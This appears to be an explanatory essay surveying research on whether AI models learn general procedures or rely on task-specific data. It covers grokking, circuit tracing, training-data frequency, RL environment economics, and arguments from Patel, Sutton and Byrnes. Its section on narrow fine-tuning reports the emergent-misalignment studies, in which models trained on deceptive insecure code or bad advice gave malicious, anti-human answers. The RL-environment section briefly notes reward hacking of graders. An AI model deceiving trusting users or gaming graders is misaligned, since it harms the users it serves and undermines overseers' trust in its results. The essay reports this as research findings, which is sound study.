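The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The output is the number with the highest score, which is 2.

With 113 numbers on one circle, each step is only about 3°, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network therefore used five circles at once, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times that angle. The right answer scores 1 on all five. An answer that is off by one scores 0.71 on the first circle but −0.97 on the last. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the wrong one about −2.

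Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five circles made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five improved the loss by 70%, which suggests that the network did not need the rest. This test matters because researchers can easily find patterns in a network that play no part in its answers.

The researchers also tracked how the method developed. The network memorised the training examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. The circles then formed until about pass 9,400, but accuracy on unseen sums stayed low because the memorised answers were still interfering. Accuracy rose suddenly in the last phase, when the network shed those answers, although the method behind the improvement had been developing gradually.

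Another kind of network can reach the same solution. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator, given the numbers as pictures, also learned to add them with trigonometric identities. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work which found that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task.

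### Why the rule displaces the stored answers

A network that has memorised its training set can still go on to learn a rule, even though it already gets those examples right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights. If two mechanisms inside a network give the same answers, training with weight decay gradually strengthens the one that needs smaller weights and weakens the other. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the rule needs no change, so adding training examples favours the rule.

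This is the compression argument with weight size in place of bits, and it has the advantage of being testable. Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorise, and others on enough correct sums that they used the rule instead. The memorising networks did need larger weights as the training set grew, while the rule-using ones did not.

Their theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. If storing examples is more efficient for small training sets and learning the rule is more efficient for large ones, there must be a critical size in between. A network that has already learned the rule should then lose it if training continues on a set below that size. They took networks with 100% accuracy on unseen sums and continued training them on a small part of the same data. Accuracy on sums outside that part fell to near zero, which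 they call "ungrokking". The smaller set contained no false or new examples, so the only change was the number of examples to store.

This result is strong evidence, because a theory that merely fitted the known results need not have predicted it. It also means that a general procedure can be lost after it is learned.

But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues trained the network that took a million steps without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that ordinary training has a similar but weaker effect.

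A lack of space to memorise answers can't fully explain why networks learn rules either. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on division tables. Many of the smaller ones had enough space to memorise the answers but still learned the rule with no delay. The researchers attribute this to speed. They compared how long each network took to memorise a table of random answers with how long it took to learn division. Small networks learned the rule faster than they could memorise. Larger networks memorised faster, and past a certain size they memorised first and generalised later.

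The point where the two speeds crossed roughly predicted the size at which the delay began, although it was off by a consistent margin. Song and Ye also used it to predict that no size of network would reliably memorise first on larger tables, those with a modulus above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried memorised first in all ten runs.

The delay itself may therefore matter less than its fame suggests. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. The evidence for the view is the procedure that the network ends up with, whether it learns it early or late.

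It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier models. Varma and colleagues point out that their account of the sudden switch depends on there being only two ways to learn an arithmetic table, a complete rule or a list of answers, with nothing in between. Language requires spelling, grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else, and each could have many partial solutions that vary slightly in efficiency. If so, researchers would expect a model to improve gradually and unevenly, learning a full procedure for some tasks and a mix of partial solutions for others.

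### What variety does

The compression argument is about the amount of data, but supporters usually stress its variety. A million copies of the same ten sums would not teach a network to add. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested variety directly. They trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, with about 90 million weights, on a pattern game. After "cup tree cup, dog sun", the next word should be "dog", because the pattern is ABA. After "cup tree tree, dog sun", it should be "sun", because the pattern is ABB. (The real experiment used arbitrary tokens rather than English words.)

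A network can do well at this game without learning the pattern itself. To test this, the researchers computed the network's average internal state after ABA examples and after ABB examples. They then gave it a new ABA problem, subtracted the ABA average from its internal state and added the ABB average, without changing the words. If the network represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should switch to the ABB answer. The flip rate is the share of problems where this happened.

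| What the researchers varied | Little variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Rules (with 100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that only ever play one role, A or B | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The last row is the most informative. When every token had a fixed role in training, a network could learn which tokens were As and which were Bs and ignore the pattern. Its accuracy on new examples of the same kind was still near perfect. But when the researchers swapped the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed. Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed, even though their tokens also had fixed roles. So networks with equally good scores on ordinary test examples had learned different things, depending on how varied their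 training data was.

With small vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, much longer training raised the flip rate sharply, similar to what happens in grokking. This happened without weight decay, which supports the suspicion that something else in training can favour general solutions.

Li and Webb also tried a plain network with no attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate different parts of its input. This network reached a flip rate of 100% too, but needed about twice as many training steps. Marcus's view that networks need a built-in symbolic component did not hold for this small task.

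The same pattern appeared in a second game, in which the network had to remember which attribute belonged to which person ("Alice friendly, Bob tall" and then "Bob"). Fixed roles lowered the flip rate in this game from 100% to 44%.

These networks trained only on the games. Other researchers had found a mechanism in large models for working out a pattern and applying it. The networks developed the part that works out the pattern, but not the parts that large models use to apply it. Their training also covered the variations evenly, unlike web text. GPT-4's trouble with uncommon cipher shifts is consistent with this difference, since a model can predict text that mostly uses a few shifts without learning a method for all of them.

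### Tracing a sum in a large model

Nobody can read the weights of a large model the way Nanda and colleagues read their small one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an indirect method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method. The researchers train a "replacement model" to imitate parts of the original using components that people can interpret, called features. A feature might be active whenever the text concerns Texas, for instance. They then trace which features affect which others, and check the result by changing those features in the original model.

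In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had worked out the state and used it to find the capital, although it also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

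For 36 + 59, the researchers found two paths that ran in parallel. One roughly estimated the total, putting it somewhere in the low nineties. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which means that the total ends in 5. Together, the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to add and to explain addition from different parts of its training.

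The last-digit feature was also active in text that contained no sums, such as journal references. If a journal published its first volume in 1960 and one volume a year after that, its 36th came out in 1995, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. To predict the year in such a reference, the model has to add a number ending in 9 to one ending in 6, and it used the same feature as for the written sum. If the model had only stored cases, there would be no reason for arithmetic problems and bibliographies to share a component.

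The finding doesn't settle the dispute, though. The last-digit path is a small table of stored answers, much like the single-digit sums that children learn by heart. The model assembled its procedure from memorised pieces, and that procedure might not work in base 9 or for ten-digit numbers. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose the published examples from the successes. Those examples show that such mechanisms exist in one model from 2024, but not how much of its work, or that of a current model, relies on them.

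A reused addition feature falls some way short of the standard that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues set. In their view, a model truly applies a procedure only if it can work out how to use it on an unfamiliar set of items, and a test must rule out both memory and extrapolation from the examples in the prompt.

### Which documents a model learned from

Another way to tell procedures from stored answers is to identify which training documents affected an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents changed the probability of a given answer. Half of the questions were factual and half required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line.

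For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on its own set of documents. For mathematical questions, they hardly ever contained the answer, but tended to show how to solve that type of problem with other numbers, in worked examples or computer code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too.

Supporters would expect this if the models had learned a method. It is also compatible with the more modest reading that the models generalised only to new numbers within a known task type, because the documents demonstrated the procedure that the question required. The study did not include a task whose method was missing from the data. The researchers also searched only five million documents, a small sample of a pretraining set, and the influence scores are approximations.

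### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning has produced more surprising generalisation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 demonstrations in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

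The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. So the code alone did not cause the harmful behaviour. The cause seems to have been that the demonstrations implied the assistant would deceive someone who trusted it.

Other groups have since reproduced and extended the result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found an internal feature linked to villainous characters in the pretraining text. Fine-tuning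 on bad advice strengthened this feature, and further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns only the kinds of task in its fine-tuning data. But they don't show that 6,000 demonstrations taught the model anything new. The OpenAI finding suggests that the model had already learned a general representation of bad characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning made it more likely to act like one. The model also carried a disposition over to unrelated questions, rather than a skill. Even if training on bad code makes a model malicious on every subject, it may still need separate training to become skilled in each one.

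## The view that each ability needs its own training data

Supporters of this view think a model can write code, draft contracts and solve equations because developers gave it large amounts of training material for each, and that it gains a new ability mainly when they add material for that too. They can accept that models learn real procedures, but they claim that a model needs far more data than a person does for each ability and gets too little help from the abilities it already has.

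In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe the uneven abilities of AI models. Models then could solve hard mathematics problems but still claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Karpathy later linked this pattern to reinforcement learning, because it improves abilities fastest where a program can check the answer.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar puzzle in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A model with excellent benchmark scores can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. Sutskever suspects that developers choose reinforcement learning environments with the benchmarks in mind, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness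 if models also generalise poorly.

Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every known problem and becomes one of the best. He and Patel both expected a second student, who practises for 100 hours and also does very well, to have the better career. Sutskever said models are an even more extreme case than the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

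The analogy illustrates Sutskever's view, but it isn't evidence that models learn this way. He attributed the second student's success to the "it" factor, which he did not define.

### How performance grows with frequency

If each ability depends on its own data, models should do better on things that come up more often in training. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), using image models, which learn from captioned pictures that anyone can search. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as goldfish, and counted the training pictures that both showed the object and named it in the caption. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and the rest generated pictures.

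CLIP's accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(count)

Each tenfold increase in pictures therefore adds the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model recognises 40% of wombats after training on 1,000 pictures of them and 50% after 10,000. It would then need 100,000 pictures to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

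Near-copies of the test pictures in the training data could have produced this trend. To check, the researchers removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million. Models trained on the rest were less accurate, but the trend remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with a deliberately different mix of concepts, which makes it less likely that the trend arises only because rare objects are harder to recognise.

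Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for the more capable models.

Language models show a similar pattern for facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether OLMo, an earlier version of the open model Olmo 3, can recall it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the more often pairs such as France and Paris occur together in the data, the more likely the model is to represent the link between country and capital in a simple, uniform way.

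But facts are a poor test of this view, since people can't know a country's capital either until someone tells them. Evidence about procedures is more relevant, and it is mixed. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied how models learn to identify which of two things has the higher value, such as which of two cities is larger. A model can guess by choosing the name that appeared more often in its training data, or by always choosing the name in the same position in the question. In runs where the density of relevant data was 0.01% or zero, the model never learned to compare the real values and kept choosing by position.

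*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found the opposite for 37 concepts, mostly standards for judging a piece of work. How often a concept's name appeared in a public training corpus did not explain the order in which models learned the concepts. Models learned some compact procedures, such as splitting a long proof into lemmas, much earlier than their frequency predicted, and learned "active voice" much later. Counting names is a crude measure, though, because common words such as "active" appear in many unrelated sentences.

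Models would also need less data if they could combine what they know about separate things. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on pictures whose objects had never all appeared together in its training data. CLIP found the right picture for a caption about as often as it did with familiar combinations. How often each object appeared in the training data predicted CLIP's success, so a model needs many pictures of each object but not of every combination.

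In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) measured how much more often two words occur together in the pretraining data than chance would predict. This measure separates unusual pairings from rare objects. CLIP was 14 percentage points less accurate on the most unusual 5% of pairings than on the most usual 5%. The largest model they tested did only slightly better than the smallest.

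They then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning CLIP on photographs with a small picture of another object pasted in. On new photographs of that kind, the gap between usual and unusual pairings fell from 10 points to 1. On fully generated pictures of unusual pairings, the fine-tuning made almost no difference. Supporters of this view would expect that result, because the extra data helped only with the kind of picture it contained.

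### How developers supply a skill

The web has many captioned pictures but few records of someone filing an expense report from start to finish, so developers pay for such material. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI around the start of 2026, gathered information from 18 people who build or use RL environments.

To teach a model to use spreadsheets, for example, a supplier might proceed as follows.

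1. The supplier builds a copy of Excel that a model can operate, and defines the available actions, such as clicking and typing.
2. Someone who knows the work writes tasks. Each consists of an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the result with a correct one. A single spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks.
3. The supplier looks for ways to get a high score without doing the work, known as reward hacking, and repairs the grader. This usually takes many rounds.
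4. The developer trains the model on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

The tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. Common algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time before training started. One suggested dropping a task once the model's success rate on it reached about 70%.

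If a model can't yet succeed at a task at all, developers can start with expert demonstrations. They also use demonstrations when good solutions are easy to produce but hard to grade automatically. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, marking criteria and explanations of their reasoning. He cites job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files.

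Barber and Denain report these prices:

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | About $2,400 |

They also cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, if none of it went on the environments themselves. That is small compared with the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

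### What the spending implies

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this market reveals a weakness in the models. People don't rehearse every program they might need before starting a job. If models could soon learn at work as people do, training them on web browsers and Excel in advance would be pointless. If they can't, AGI is not close. So he finds it odd that some people expect AGI within a few years and are also enthusiastic about RL environments.

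He draws on a blog post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which compares current AI training with the expert systems of the 1980s. Engineers built those systems by interviewing specialists and coding their rules by hand. Developers now pay specialists for worked examples and train a model to imitate them. Millidge thinks the need for so much expert material implies that models still lack the core learning ability an AGI would have.

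Millidge also argues that better data explains much of the progress usually credited to better algorithms. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes most of the difference to training data that matches the skills people test. But Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relevance. He admits he has no detailed evidence, and suggests training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on 2022 data and, separately, on 2025 data, with the same amount of computing, to see whether the design or the data matters more.

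The comparison with expert systems is also imperfect, because an expert system has only the rules engineers wrote into it, whereas a network trained on examples can learn a rule that nobody wrote down. The small network that learned modular addition did this.

Patel's argument from spending has met two main replies. The economic one is that even if a model could learn to use a browser at work, it would be wasteful for every copy to learn this separately when a developer can train the skill once and share it with all of them. Patel accepts this for common tools, but he thinks most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one workplace.

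Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was easy to train for, since image classification is a standard problem. Patel replies that nobody will build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task, whereas a human assistant would learn both on the job.

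The other reply is that developers only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers can then work out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel answers that automating AI research doesn't require training a model to make consultants' slides, so the developers' purchases suggest that they expect to keep adding skills one by one. He also doubts that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for decades.

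The purchases show that current models benefit from specific training, but they are weaker evidence about future models. Even a company that expects its models to learn on the job within two years has reason to buy an environment that pays for itself within one. Developers also seem to expect some transfer between skills. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should be similar and draw on common skills. But the founder of an environment company said that mathematics tasks, though easy to make, don't transfer so well to other abilities. The effect of reinforcement learning on untrained tasks is more direct evidence about transfer than companies' purchases are.

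### Comparing people and models

In June 2026 Patel compared the amount of language that people and models learn from. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, at 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words. Patel puts the total at about 200 million tokens, though the true figure is a little higher because some words take more than one token. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

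| Tokens used to train the model | Compared with a person's 200 million |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 times as many |
| 20 trillion | 100,000 times as many |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 times as many |

Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which is the top of this range. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the gap is about a hundred thousand fold. Both figures are so large that small corrections hardly matter, which is why critics question whether the two totals measure the same thing.

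Some object that people also learn from sight, sound and touch. Patel says that counting these would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had only 200 times as much data as a person. But Yann LeCun, counting the signals that travel along the optic nerve, estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data as a large language model. Patel replies that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others, so sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent.

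Another objection is that evolution did much of the training in advance. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to contain a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome would actually fit into less than one gigabyte, because it has about 3 billion letters and each needs only two bits. He thinks evolution supplied a good learning process, and that people acquire the equivalent of a model's weights during their own lives.

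In the 2025 interview, Sutskever gave evolution more credit, but only for some skills. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born well prepared for both. He recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, and people still learn them quickly. He concluded that people simply have a better way of learning. This doesn't quite follow, because mathematics may build on older abilities such as spatial reasoning.

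Prior knowledge, innate or learned, accounts for some of people's speed. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise things such as ladders and monsters by sight. People finished the original in under two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the hardest version. Comparing a person playing a new game with a network that starts from random weights therefore favours the person.

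### Would bigger models or more repetition close the gap?

The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, whereas Patel puts the largest models at around 5 trillion weights. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so perhaps models only need to grow. Patel argues that this would not be enough. He uses a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to their training runs in 2022:

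loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

If developers split their computing optimally between model size and data, the size penalty is about 0.82 times the data penalty (0.28/0.34). An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty 1.82 times as high. This means dividing the amount of data by 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Even an infinitely large model would need at least a tenth of the data, whereas people need only a hundred-thousandth.

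One limit of the calculation is that developers often make models smaller than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. The size penalty is then a larger share of the loss. If the size penalty were three times the data penalty, an infinitely large model could manage with about 140 times less data, which is still far from a hundred thousand times less. A more serious problem is that the formula measures how well a model predicts text. People are worse at this than even old language models, so the formula can't be used to estimate how much text a person needs.

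Repetition could explain another part of the gap. Brains appear to replay recent experiences during rest and sleep, so a person may learn from a single event several times. Developers have had so much new text that they have had little reason to reuse it. Training a model on the same text about four times lowers the loss almost as much as training it on four times as much new text. But the benefit shrinks with further repeats, and a person would have to replay every word 100,000 times to match a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning already relies on heavy repetition. Patel notes that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

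### The data needed for the next skill

Critics who stress prior knowledge say in-context learning is the fair comparison with human learning. An adult learning a new programming language has had decades of education, so the equivalent is a pretrained model given the manual in its prompt. Current models can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once. By this measure, they can learn from about as little data as people do.

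Patel accepts for the sake of argument that pretraining only makes up for evolution, but replies that this doesn't explain why each further skill needs so much data. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, whereas in his view a model does, even after pretraining. This is a better argument than one based on total token count, because it compares the person and the model after both have had a general education.

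But a comparison between people and models depends on what each is learning. Developers hire hundreds of experts to make a model reliable at professional work across many situations, and people need years of training to reach that standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, points out that an American doctor spends four years at medical school and another four as a resident, after a first degree. Even so, a medical student learns from far fewer cases than a model does.

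Learning in context is also temporary. In an earlier essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, Patel describes writing with a language model whose suggestions were poor for the first four paragraphs. After he rewrote those paragraphs himself, the suggestions became good, but the model lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Mowshowitz thinks Patel could have saved such corrections and put them into the next prompt. That might work for one writer's style, but a job involves many more details that nobody has written down.

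Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the two kinds of learning differ less than Patel claims. In his view, people at work mostly learn by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, much as models do in reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree and says models are improving at both.

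Developers could test this by counting the demonstrations and graded tasks that each new generation of models needs to reach the same standard in an unfamiliar skill. If the number fell steeply, separate data for each ability would matter less. Patel thinks it isn't clear that training has become much more efficient in recent years, and attributes most of the progress to wider and better data.

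## The view that imitation alone cannot discover

Supporters of this view accept that a model trained on examples can recombine them, and some accept that it learns real procedures. They doubt it could discover something no demonstrator has shown, because copying never requires it to try an idea and see whether it worked. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that a model that only imitates can't tell which of its new ideas are good. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that such a model can't copy the process by which people and some programs keep learning.

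### Variation, evaluation and retention

Sutton made his argument in a 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery". He divides discovery into three steps, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. A system produces different options (variation), tests them (evaluation) and keeps the ones that work (selective retention). He finds this pattern in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning.

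A model that only imitates still produces variation, because it usually picks each token partly at random. Suppose it writes a hundred attempted proofs and one happens to be correct. If nobody checks them, the correct one is no more likely to be kept than the other 99. In Sutton's words, "it flickers away and is lost". He thinks much of generative AI fits an old joke about research papers, that the good parts aren't new and the new parts aren't good. When the output is good, he gives most of the credit to the training material.

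The evaluation can come from outside the model. A person can pick the best of several generated images, or there can be a clear test, such as checkmate, a formally valid proof or a program that runs. Sutton therefore credits several AI systems with true discovery, including AlphaGo, whose 37th move in one game against a champion surprised Go experts; AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that software can check; and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He also says imitation can be extremely useful, and that novelty is often unwelcome, for example in a summary.

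### How many systems only imitate?

According to The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), Sutton's target in the talk is generative AI trained by supervised learning, in which he includes every large language model. The Decoder describes the target as "ordinary" generative AI that doesn't evaluate its output while running. Both descriptions fit a model that has only been through pretraining, but they fit a current reasoning model poorly, because developers also train it on its own scored attempts and it often checks its work before answering.

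Claude Code is a language model that can run programs and read the results. If it can make discoveries, being a language model does not prevent discovery. The Context concludes that Sutton is right about the need for evaluation, but that his own counterexamples refute his verdict on language models. His claim still holds for models that only imitate, but few of the leading chatbots are limited to imitation.

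AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also on Sutton's list but is an awkward case for his view. Its developers used supervised learning, training it mostly on structures that laboratories had already determined. It also estimates how accurate each prediction is likely to be, but it learned to do that from the same kind of data. So a system can apparently learn to do some evaluation from examples.

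Language models might do this too, since their training text contains many demonstrations of evaluation, such as code reviews and marked homework. A developer could ask a purely imitative model for a hundred ideas, have it grade them and put the best ones back into its prompt. All three of Sutton's steps would then rely on imitation, and the outcome would depend on how well the model graded. In early tests, Kambhampati's group found that models made their plans worse by checking them, but this result applies to particular models, and better grading could reverse it.

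Psychologists have long argued over a similar account of human creativity. Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creativity requires "blind variation and selective retention". Simonton wrote in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that the dispute was still unresolved more than half a century later, perhaps because neither side had properly defined "creativity" or "blindness". Simonton distinguishes how likely an idea is to occur to someone, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand.

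Training has already made sensible continuations more likely, so a language model's guesses are far from blind, and it may need fewer attempts and less evaluation to find something useful. But Simonton holds that the more a person could foresee an idea's value, the less creative the idea is. By his definition, good guesses that a model's training made obvious would be useful but not very creative.

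### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Sutton regards learning from text as learning to resemble the people who wrote it. In an earlier interview, he said that large language models are about "mimicking people", whereas reinforcement learning is about understanding the world. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that a model would have to build a picture of the world to reproduce trillions of tokens of internet text, but Sutton disagreed.

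Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, had already argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He argues that this task can require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of that text had. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves.

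Someone writing such a list can choose 101 and 103, multiply them and write "10403, 101, 103". A predictor is given 10403 first and has to find the factors. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to factor the product in a reasonable time.

The training loss reflects this difference. There are 143 three-digit primes, so a predictor that guesses evenly among them gives 101 a probability of 1/143 and has a loss of log₂ 143, or about 7.2 bits. A predictor that can factor the number has a loss of zero. Training therefore favours an ability that the author may not have. Similarly, when a scientific paper describes its methods before its results, a predictor does best if it can work out the results, which the experimenter only had to record.

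This weakens the assumption that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. But training may favour an ability without producing it, and no language model has learned to factor enormous numbers this way. A good predictor of people also reproduces their mistakes. If a writer would probably get a sum wrong, the best prediction is the wrong answer, even if the model could calculate the right one. A model could therefore have an ability that doesn't show in its ordinary output.

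Critics of Yudkowsky's post replied that his title claims more than his argument supports. He shows that the training task is prediction, but this doesn't establish what kind of system the training produces. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that people are predictors in the same sense, since their brains predict what they will sense next. If so, we can't conclude that a system is unable to discover anything just because it learned by prediction.

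### Copying the player without the learning

Sutton's last step, after a model makes a discovery and recognises it, is to keep what it found. That takes continual learning, which most current AI systems lack, according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?* Sutton calls continual learning the big missing requirement for the systems he wants to build. Today's networks often overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, and they can gradually lose the ability to learn.

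In "You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn" (March 2026), Byrnes argues that many AI researchers treat continual learning as a memory problem, when the harder part is building new knowledge. AlphaZero, for example, started with random weights and became an expert at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. People also change a great deal over a 20-year career, and Byrnes says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those years.

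His main example is a deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games such as Breakout. For each possible move, the network estimates how many points it will collect from then on. After making a move, it adjusts the estimate towards a target:

target = *r* + γ × (the estimate for the best next move)

Here *r* is the number of points the move earned, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose the network predicted 5 points from a move, but the move earned 1 and the network now predicts 6 more. If we ignore γ, the target is 7, so training raises the prediction from 5 towards 7. After a great many such changes to its weights, the network plays well.

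Byrnes imagines using behaviour cloning to train a transformer to predict each move the network makes as it improves over a million steps. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. He accepts that the transformer could copy how the network played, but doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it used strategies that weren't in the demonstrations.

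His reason is that the teacher improved by changing its weights, with each change building on earlier ones. The transformer's weights are now fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input. These pass through a fixed number of layers, one after another. A reader of the post estimated that a transformer with *D* layers can perform roughly *D* learning steps each time it produces a token, regardless of prompt length. With 100 layers, that is about 100 steps, compared with the teacher's millions.

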